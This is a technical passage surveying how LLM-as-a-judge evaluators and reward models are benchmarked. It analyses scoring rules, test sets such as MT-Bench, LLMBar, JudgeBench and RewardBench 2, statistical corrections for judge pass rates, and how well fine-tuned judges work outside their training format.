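The result is less surprising than the judges' sizes suggest. The large judge was not trained for the task and had matched GPT-4o's labels much less closely in the earlier test. The small one had learned to imitate GPT-4o, which also gave the final grades. Xie and colleagues did not test rewards from a fine-tuned judge that writes its verdicts, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the probe from the benefit of training.

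The larger probes matched GPT-4o's labels better but trained worse models. Xie and colleagues found that these probes gave many attempts nearly the same extreme reward. Training learns from differences between attempts at the same question, so a judge that scores almost all of them close to 1 provides little guidance. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough to predict how well its rewards will train a model.

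Two checks give some evidence that the model did not just learn to produce the answers GPT-4o grades highly. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the model trained with the small probe to the untrained model in 72 of 100 pairs of answers. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Both checks compared it with the untrained model. Only GPT-4o's grades, 0.643 against 0.594, show it ahead of the model trained with the large judge.

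## How test sets and scoring rules change the result

On the 999 pairs of PandaLM's test set, PandaLM-7B is right 59.3% of the time according to its developers, Wang and colleagues, and 69.0% of the time according to Huang and colleagues. Both papers use the same human labels. GPT-4 gains almost as much between the two, while GPT-3.5 barely moves and drops from second place to third:

| Judge | Accuracy in PandaLM's paper | Accuracy in the later study |
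|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | 69.0% |

The set-ups differ in at least three ways. Wang and colleagues ran every judge with the responses in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, whereas Huang and colleagues describe no order swap. Huang and colleagues also wrote some prompts of their own and used GPT-4-1106, while the PandaLM paper does not specify its version of GPT-4. A new version and a new prompt could explain GPT-4's gain but can hardly explain PandaLM's, because Huang and colleagues used PandaLM's released weights and stayed close to its original prompt.

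GPT-4 called more ties than people did, which limits how often the two could agree. When people compared LLaMA's answers with Bloom's, they preferred LLaMA 72 times and Bloom 28 times, and called 11 ties. GPT-4 preferred LLaMA 58 times and Bloom 15 times, and called 38 ties. With these totals, the two could agree on at most 58 + 15 + 11 = 84 of the 111 pairs, or 76%.

Over the whole set, GPT-4 called 330 ties and people called 105. At least 225 of GPT-4's ties were therefore wrong, which capped its accuracy at 77.5%. The GPT-4 in the later study judged 757 pairs correctly, 17 fewer than that cap allows, so it almost certainly called far fewer ties.

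Judging each pair in only one order might be enough to explain PandaLM's gain. When its verdict flips with the order of the responses, the swap rule records a tie, which is wrong if people preferred one response. With a single order, PandaLM would be right on about half of these pairs, so about 194 of them would account for the 97 correct pairs it gained. The original test recorded 297 ties for PandaLM, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many came from flipped verdicts.

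GPT-3.5 had similar accuracy in both tests but seems to have behaved very differently. It called 318 ties in the first. In the second, its macro-F1 was 0.46, and a judge with the same accuracy that never called a tie would get about 0.45. This suggests that GPT-3.5 had almost stopped calling ties, getting some additional pairs right but picking the wrong winner in others.

### Labels from people

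*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

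The best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 81%. Both figures leave out ties, and GPT-4's contradictory verdicts count as ties, so more than a third of its comparisons with the judges are excluded. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the judges 66% of the time on both parts of the questions, while the judges agreed with one another 63% of the time on the first part and 67% on the second.

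Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When ties were excluded, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Adding a few weak systems to a test set would therefore make any reasonable judge look better.

Removing disputed items can also raise a judge's score. PandaLM's developers kept about 40% of their original pairs after removing disputed ones. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the clear pairs and 50% of the disputed ones. It would score 80% on the filtered set but 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% on the original set.

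The human-preference part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) contains 16,038 pairs in several languages. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.1% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs, while Sun and colleagues had reported 60.4% for the same model. The two papers differ by only 0.3 points on RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, so the gap on PPE is probably because one paper counts tied votes and the other leaves them out. If the model never correctly identified a tie, about 37% of the votes would have to be ties to explain the gap.

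### Labels from a teacher model or a checkable answer

A teacher model can label a large test set cheaply, but an evaluator's score then measures its agreement with the teacher. GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's test set, and Huang and colleagues found that even GPT-4-1106 matched only 84.2% of the labels.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer is objectively better because it follows the instruction and the other does not. They took 100 pairs from existing preference data, after correcting or discarding those without a clear winner. In the other 319, the wrong answer often looks better. To make many of these, they had a weaker model answer the real instruction and a stronger model or a person answer a similar but different one. The second answer is polished but doesn't follow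 the real instruction, so a judge that goes by style will pick it.

Zeng and colleagues also filtered the adversarial pairs with four ChatGPT-based judges, each shown every pair in both orders. They dropped a pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. ChatGPT later scored below chance on the remaining pairs, which is unsurprising because the filter had favoured pairs that ChatGPT got wrong.

Experts agreed on 94% of LLMBar's pairs, compared with 81% of MT-Bench's when ties are excluded. This is the fairer comparison because LLMBar has no ties. Zeng and colleagues instead cite 63% for MT-Bench, against a chance level of 50%, but that 63% counts ties, and Zheng and colleagues put chance at 33% when ties count. LLMBar's labels are still clearer than MT-Bench's, but by much less than the LLMBar paper suggests.

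Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from pairs of answers meant to differ in correctness and little else. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. Programs checked the answers against known solutions, and a second model caught correct answers that had failed only because of their format. This produced 350 pairs, of which 154 test general knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. Right and wrong answers have almost the same average length, 562 and 561 tokens, so a preference for long answers doesn't help an evaluator.

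A model is at a disadvantage when it judges pairs of its own answers, because the pairs come from questions it finds hard. Tan and colleagues measured this with a further 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o's pairs, Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. On Sonnet's own pairs, Sonnet scored 44.8% and GPT-4o scored 53.9%.

### Contradictory verdicts

JudgeBench also presents each pair in both orders, but its scoring differs from PandaLM's. Contradictory verdicts and two ties both count as wrong, while a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other count as correct. PandaLM returned a tie in 479 of 700 judgements and scored 13.1%, partly because its short input limit forced Tan and colleagues to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

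Tan and colleagues compare all scores with a random baseline of 50%. That baseline fits a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer when the order of the two responses is reversed. A judge that guesses again for each order has to be right both times, so it would score only 25% on average. JudgeLM-7B's score of 25.1% is therefore about what random guessing in each order would achieve, although it looks much worse than chance against the 50% baseline.

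Qian and colleagues report both plain accuracy and the share of pairs a judge gets right in both answer orders. The version of JudgeBench they use has 620 pairs, the same number as the GPT-4o and Claude sets combined. Their own judge, JudgePanel, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on written discussions among several models.

| Judge | Plain accuracy | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| JudgePanel | 74.5% | 68.0% |
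| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 67.1% | 53.0% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.1% | 46.9% |

The stricter rule swaps second and third place and lowers Llama's score by 16 points. On RewardBench, Llama's score drops by only 4.7 points, from 84.5% to 79.8%. An answer's position seems to matter most when the answers are hard for the judge to tell apart.

### RewardBench and its successor

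*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models as well as judges that write verdicts. Its 2,985 pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning. They come from older collections, including MT-Bench and LLMBar, so good scores on RewardBench and LLMBar are not independent evidence. Each reasoning pair compares a correct mathematical solution or program with a faulty one. Tan and colleagues found that the best model reached 97% on the reasoning pairs, and suspect that some of the material had entered the models' training data.

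*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. In most of the test, the judge must find the one good answer among four, which lowers the score expected from random guessing to 25%. To label the answers, programs check constraints such as avoiding the letter u, two language models must agree on factual accuracy, and people checked every mathematics item.

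Another 102 prompts have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". For these prompts, a judge should score every right answer above every wrong one. It also loses credit if the gap between its scores for two right answers is larger than the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers.

RewardBench 2 averages its six domains equally, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. Under this rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4. Weighting the domains by their number of prompts puts Skywork ahead, at about 84.4 to Gemini's 80.4, because Gemini's strengths are mathematics and precise instructions, two of the smaller domains. Neither average is more correct, and for someone who needs a judge for mathematics, the score in that domain alone is more useful.

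RewardBench is now nearly solved. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, several judges scored above 90%, and JudgePanel reached 93.3% after extra training on a few hundred related examples. LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs were close to solved in 2023, when GPT-4 reached 96% with the best prompt. MT-Bench also leaves little room to measure improvement, because GPT-4 already agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

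JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 left more room for improvement when their papers appeared. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 80.9% on JudgeBench and judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. The best model on RewardBench 2 scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are not the current limits.

### Single answers and whole systems

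A difference in accuracy on single answers can disappear when judges compare whole systems. On PandaLM's test set, GPT-3.5 was more accurate than PandaLM-7B, yet each agreed with people on which system was better in nine of the ten pairings. GPT-3.5 differed from people only on OPT and Pythia, which it scored as a 30 to 30 draw, while people preferred Pythia by 53 to 32. GPT-4 agreed with people in all ten pairings, but ten are too few to rank the three judges.

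A test score may also fail to predict how useful a judge is in training, as it did for the probe judges. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with how well reward models picked the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the results depended heavily on whether the reward model came from the same model family as the model being trained, so the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best choice.

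### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Often a judge marks each answer as good or bad, and the developer reports the share that passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct this figure with a formula from medical screening. Let q₁ be the share of good answers that the judge passes, q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects, and θ the true share of good answers. The pass rate is then

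p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a chatbot's answers, and it recognises 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. Then θ, the true share of good answers, is 0.5/0.7, or 71%. The judge's 70% is nearly right because it wrongly rejected about as many good answers as it wrongly passed bad ones. If the judge passes 40% of another chatbot's answers, the true share is 0.2/0.7, or 29%. The true gap between the two chatbots is therefore 43 points, although their pass rates differ by only 30.

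*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide the fact that it passes nearly everything. Balanced accuracy, the average of q₁ and q₀, reveals this problem. On *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for agents that operate computers, the top-ranked judge changes when balanced accuracy replaces accuracy.

The formula also works only if the judge is clearly better than chance, an assumption that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 85% of bad ones, the denominator is only 0.05, and a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the estimate.

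### Error bars

In practice, q₁ and q₀ come from a sample of answers that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. With n answers judged by the model alone, and m₁ good and m₀ bad answers in the labelled sample, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

For the first chatbot, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, this gives 71% plus or minus 8 points at 95% confidence. Judging millions more answers removes only the first term and narrows the margin to 6.8 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling more answers of the kind that contributes most to it. Here that means about 125 good and 75 bad answers, which lowers the margin slightly, to 6.5 points.

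If the developer ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot instead, the margin would be 6.3 points, smaller than with the corrected judge. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone, and even then only when the true share is near one half. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

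Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's pass rate on all answers and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones. With 200 random labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the margin in the example is about 5.0 points. Without the judge, people would have to label roughly 320 answers to get the same margin. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this number the effective sample size and uses it to measure how much labelling a judge saves. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than the screening formula.

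This method needs labelled answers that resemble the new ones. Suppose only half of the labelled answers are good. The judge passes 55% of them, 5 points too many, so the method subtracts 5 points from the chatbot's 70% and gets 65% instead of 71%. The screening formula still gives 71%, because q₁ and q₀ do not depend on the mixture of good and bad answers, but they can depend on which system wrote the answers. A judge biased towards one chatbot's style may pass more of its bad answers, and labels on another chatbot's answers would not reveal this.

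## Whether fine-tuned judges work outside their training format

Developers train a fine-tuned judge on thousands of examples in one prompt format and usually test it in the same format. Users may instead need a grade rather than a choice between responses, an evaluation of a whole conversation, or a check for one particular fault. Huang and colleagues tested four judges from 2023 on such uses in a 2024 study, revised in 2025, and concluded that they are not a general substitute for GPT-4.

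### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran the released versions of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on all four judges' test sets, changing the prompts only where the task required it. Three of the sets contain pairs of answers. The set from Prometheus contains single answers with grades from 1 to 5, so the last column gives Pearson correlations:

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
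|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

Prometheus did best on its own test but was right on only 29.0% of PandaLM's pairs, below the 47.2% for always answering "2". The prompt asked for two grades after a single piece of feedback, a format Prometheus had never produced in training. When it graded each answer separately and a program compared the grades, its accuracy rose to 45.3%, so the form of the request caused part of the failure. The printed prompt for grading single answers also leaves out the reference answer, which was the omission that most lowered Prometheus's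 performance in its developers' tests.

Prometheus did better on Auto-J's test than JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5 when it graded each answer separately. People had called many of the test's pairs ties, and a scale with only five grades can easily give two answers the same grade. Separate grades also don't depend on the order of the answers.

Judges' performance often fell much less when they moved from one set of pairs to another. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat PandaLM by three points. PandaLM trailed JudgeLM by more on JudgeLM's test, but GPT-4 had produced that test's labels, and JudgeLM was trained to imitate GPT-4.

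Moving from comparing pairs to grading single answers was harder. JudgeLM and PandaLM reached correlations of about 0.4, while Auto-J, the only one of the four trained in both formats, came close to GPT-3.5. Its 960 graded training examples may have been enough to keep it usable for single grading, though Auto-J is also nearly twice the size of the other two.

### Conversations and misleading answers

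All four judges were trained on single-turn questions and answers. On MT-Bench, where the conversations have two turns, their accuracy ranged from 48.7% for JudgeLM to 55.2% for PandaLM, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy is close to the rate at which people agree with one another on MT-Bench when ties are included. The accuracy ranking doesn't reliably show which of the four judges is best, because JudgeLM had the lowest accuracy but the highest F1.

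Huang and colleagues also ran the judges on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and on its four adversarial sets, where the wrong answer often looks better:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Range over the adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 62.0% | 23.1–46.8% |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.0% | 16.5–42.6% |
| Auto-J-13B | 70.0% | 20.9–46.8% |
| Prometheus-7B | 53.0% | 17.4–32.6% |
| DeBERTa | 62.0% | 26.9–55.3% |
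| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2–76.6% |

The fine-tuned judges did worse than random guessing on every adversarial set. Huang and colleagues infer that these judges rely on surface features such as fluency and length. They are probably right, but the adversarial scores make the problem look worse than it is, at least for PandaLM. LLMBar's developers kept mainly the adversarial pairs that ChatGPT-based judges got wrong, and PandaLM was trained to copy GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The ordinary pairs are a fairer comparison because they weren't filtered this way, and GPT-4 still led on them by 23 to 40 points.

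DeBERTa, the small model that returns only a label, beat the four judges on all the adversarial sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to write fluent, wordy text also learns to prefer it. It is unclear from the paper whether they trained DeBERTa on LLMBar or only tested it there. If they trained it there, the comparison would be unfair.

### One aspect at a time

Three further sets test single aspects. HaluEval asks whether an answer, summary or dialogue contains invented facts, ToxicChat asks whether a message is toxic, and SALAD-Bench asks which of two answers is safer. Huang and colleagues ran Auto-J and Prometheus both with a prompt that named the aspect and with the judge's usual prompt. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for toxicity, where F1 is more informative:

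| Judge | Facts in answers | Facts in summaries | Facts in dialogues | Toxicity (F1) | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, aspect named | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 52.2 | 86.9 |
| Auto-J, usual prompt | 59.6 | 53.5 | 64.5 | 51.2 | 71.8 |
| Prometheus-7B, aspect named | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 58.1 | – |
| Prometheus-7B, usual prompt | 48.9 | 46.6 | 53.4 | 61.9 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
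| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 98.8 |

Naming the aspect to be judged made almost no difference to the fine-tuned judges' results on facts and toxicity. Huang and colleagues conclude that these judges have lost the general ability to follow instructions. However, naming safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on SALAD-Bench by 15 points, so Auto-J had kept some of that ability.

The result for Prometheus is more surprising, because its training included a thousand rubrics. One possible reason is that a model with 7 billion parameters may lack the knowledge needed to find an invented fact, whatever its rubric. Testing the same model before fine-tuning would help to separate lack of knowledge from damage done by the training, but the study did not include this test.

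### Examples and reasoning in the prompt

Users can often improve a general model by putting worked examples in the prompt or by asking it to reason first. Huang and colleagues tried both, choosing two to four examples at random from the training data. The accuracies on PandaLM's test were:

| Judge | Usual prompt | Reasoning first | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 68.2% | 68.0% | 41.1% |
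| PandaLM-7B | 69.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 72.2% | – | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.8% | 77.1% | 64.9% |

(Auto-J always reasons first, so it has no separate figure.)

When prompted to reason first, JudgeLM and PandaLM still produced their usual output. They no longer followed a simple change in instructions, which is the most direct evidence in the study that fine-tuning had narrowed them. Because they did no reasoning, their unchanged accuracy does not show that reasoning is useless to them.

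The evidence about examples is weaker. The paper states that both techniques improved the closed models by a large margin, but examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 11 points on this test and GPT-3.5's by 3 points on JudgeLM's test. JudgeLM's accuracy fell by 27 points, while PandaLM's did not change.

### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues attribute all these failures to narrow training. Instruction tuning works because its data are varied, but a judge is trained on one task with one prompt. They argue that this turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, a program that only sorts inputs into a few classes.

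To support this, they trained new judges on each of the four datasets. One version of Vicuna wrote its evaluation as text, and another had a new output layer that could return only a label or a number. The third judge was the much smaller DeBERTa:

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.83 |
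| Vicuna, label or number only | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa, label or number only | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.84 |

The ability to generate text made hardly any difference, and DeBERTa performed comparably on every test except Auto-J's. Huang and colleagues attribute that exception to DeBERTa's 512-token input limit, which many of Auto-J's examples exceed.

The three judges also agreed more with one another than with GPT-4. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 was 83 to 85 between any two of them and 64 to 65 between each of them and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

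If two judges make unrelated mistakes, the correlation between their grades should be roughly the product of their correlations with the correct grades. For the two versions of Vicuna, that product is 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.70, far below the measured 0.96. For the text-writing Vicuna and GPT-4, it is 0.83 × 0.74 = 0.61, almost the same as the measured 0.63. The trained judges therefore share most of their mistakes with one another and almost none with GPT-4. What they learned depended much more on the training data than on the type of model.

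This is good evidence that the judges fitted the same patterns, but it does not prove that they can do nothing else. Any three models that learn from one teacher's labels are likely to share mistakes. DeBERTa, a small classifier, also nearly matched the judges on these tests, so the tests cannot show whether the judges have kept the wider abilities of a language model.

Being a classifier also does not stop a judge from working on unfamiliar data. Skywork, an AI developer, trained both a reward model, which can only return a score, and a judge that writes text from Llama 3.1 8B. Tan and colleagues tested both on JudgeBench, which Skywork did not build. The reward model scored 62.3%. The judge scored 53.4%, but its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 18.9% of pairs, all of which counted as wrong. Averaged over the two orders, the judge was right 62.9% of the time, about as often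 as the reward model.

### The same model before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4 mixes the effect of fine-tuning with a large difference in general ability. Tan and colleagues made a fairer comparison on JudgeBench, between fine-tuned judges and untuned models, and found that fine-tuning had helped. The Skywork judges scored 12.6 points higher than the untuned Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters and 5.1 points higher at 70 billion.

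Older models could barely judge without fine-tuning. Mistral-7B, the base model for the smaller Prometheus 2, chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgements with one prompt and declared 618 ties with another. It scored about 7% with either prompt, while Prometheus 2 scored 34.9%. (The paper's comparison gives 38.3% for Prometheus 2, which is its score on the knowledge questions alone.)

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can harm judges whose task is to find the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. On logs built like the training data, four judges fine-tuned on the labels were right in 99.7% to 100% of cases, 41 points above GPT-4.1, but they had learned to rely on a boundary in the logs that revealed the answer. When the researchers added text that continued the task, accuracy fell by 98 and 99 points for the two judges with 1.5 billion parameters, and by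 36 and 31 points for the two with 8 billion. The same text lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning.

### Newer answers and unfamiliar questions

Even if the format doesn't change, a judge eventually has to assess answers from models that did not exist when it was trained. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using olympiad-style mathematics problems. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. A judge scored only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

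For judges trained by direct preference optimisation, the accuracies on new questions were:

| Model | Untrained, newer answers | Trained on older, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.0% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

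In this experiment, judges trained on outdated data did 4 to 7 points worse than judges retrained on the newer answers. They still did 6 to 27 points better than the untrained models.

The judges also did better on questions from their training data, even when the answers were new. Mistral 24B, trained and tested on newer models' answers, scored 79.1% on familiar questions and 69.7% on unfamiliar ones. It had evidently learned something about the particular problems as well as how to compare solutions. The drops were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 subjects. Singh and colleagues used the same judging prompt in every test, so they did not measure the effect of changing the format.

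### Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues still saw a use for fine-tuned judges. They proposed CascadedEval, in which the cheap local judge assesses every case and GPT-4 reassesses the half on which the local judge is least confident.

The measure of confidence is entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability out. For an evaluation of T tokens, with pₜᵥ for the probability of vocabulary item v at position t, the average is

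entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜᵥ log pₜᵥ

If a judge gives two possible verdicts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy at that token is 0.325. At 0.5 each, it is 0.693. (The paper calls the result a confidence score and treats higher values as more confident, so the program presumably reverses the sign.)

Some text is easy for any language model to predict, so Huang and colleagues subtract the original model's entropy from the fine-tuned judge's. If the original model's entropy at the verdict is 0.693 and the judge's is 0.325, the difference is −0.368, and the judge's certainty comes from its fine-tuning. If both are 0.325, the difference is zero.

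The accuracies in per cent were:

| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 78.9 |
| JudgeLM | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM, half to GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Auto-J | 72.8 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 69.1 |
| Auto-J, half to GPT-4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 57.7 | 77.2 |

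Combining GPT-4 with either JudgeLM or Auto-J came within two points of GPT-4 alone at half the API cost. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would be expected to achieve much of this improvement, giving 74.3% with JudgeLM and 74.0% with Auto-J. Choosing the cases by entropy added about three points. Auto-J's starting score on SALAD-Bench was also lower than it needed to be, since it had reached 86.9% there with a prompt that mentioned safety.

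Entropy did indicate which of a judge's verdicts were reliable. JudgeLM was right on 79.8% of the more confident half of PandaLM's test, compared with 67.5% of a random half. Subtracting the original model's entropy made little difference. Averaged over the four tests, JudgeLM's accuracy on the confident half was 79.6% with plain entropy and 79.1% after subtracting, while Auto-J's was 73.6% and 74.0%.

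The method needs token probabilities only from the local judge, so it would still work with closed models that don't return them. But it would send half of a user's data to another company, and avoiding that is one of the reasons for using PandaLM.

### Judges trained on several formats or by reinforcement

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the criticism concerns general-purpose models trained to copy a teacher's verdicts or people's votes. Many later developers trained their judges differently. Prometheus 2 merges a judge that grades answers with one that chooses between them, and FairJudge learns from both grades and choices for the same examples. By September 2026, reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct verdict was the dominant way to train judges that compare pairs, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language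 Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026).

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) directly tests a change of format with judges of images. The judges learned to answer "yes" or "no" about one image and then had to choose between two. The judge trained to copy example answers did much worse in the new format, even though its examples had covered several tasks, while the judge trained by reinforcement learning handled the change far better. This supports the claim that copying examples can make a judge depend on its training format, and suggests that other kinds of fine-tuning do so less. It is less certain whether the same holds for judges of text.

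Unlike Huang and colleagues, *FairJudge* (2026) argues that training for judging carries over to other settings. Its judges, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat earlier fine-tuned judges on three benchmarks, including PandaLM's test. This is progress over PandaLM, but the judges were trained on both grades and choices, so these results don't show that they can handle a format absent from their training.

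Fine-tuning also makes judges more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), M-Prometheus-3B had an inconsistency score of 0.245, compared with 0.530 for the model it was fine-tuned from.

### Specialised and general judges in 2026

Qian and colleagues compared judges on four public tests while developing JudgePanel. Besides RewardBench and the human preferences in PPE, they used RM-Bench, which has 3,981 items and tests whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style. Some of the accuracies were:

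| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 78.8% | 65.7% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 84.5% | 73.6% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General, reasoning | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Specialised | 76.3% | 66.5% | 37.8% |
| CompassJudger2-7B | Specialised | 89.2% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Specialised | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
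| JudgePanel, 14B | Specialised | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that specialised judges do not consistently beat general models. Skywork-Critic-70B scored six points higher than Llama-3.3-70B on RewardBench but only one point higher on RM-Bench and slightly lower on PPE. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model, beat every specialised judge except JudgePanel on RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench. RewardBench, where specialised judges looked best, is also the easiest of the four benchmarks.

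JudgePanel is a specialised judge, though, and it came first on all four tests. Training raised its base model, Qwen3-14B, from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. The RM-Bench score depended heavily on the type of training data. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone raised it to only 76.3%, and adding one model's written reasoning raised it to 77.6%. Fine-tuning on written discussions among several models raised it to 83.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87.5%.

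This qualifies the earlier finding that a judge gains nothing from writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning helped little on tests built like the training data, but the right kind helped considerably on a test from a different source. All four tests require a choice between answers, so JudgePanel's results do not show whether it could grade a single answer.

A user who distrusts fine-tuned judges can prompt a small general model instead, but that has risks too. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small enough to run on a personal computer and had no training as judges. The models graded 300 answers from 0 to 100, and nine people graded the same answers.

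The human graders' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is unusually high for open-ended text. Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average, and Qwen's 0.340. Both models scored the text too high on average, Llama by 23 points and Qwen by 10.

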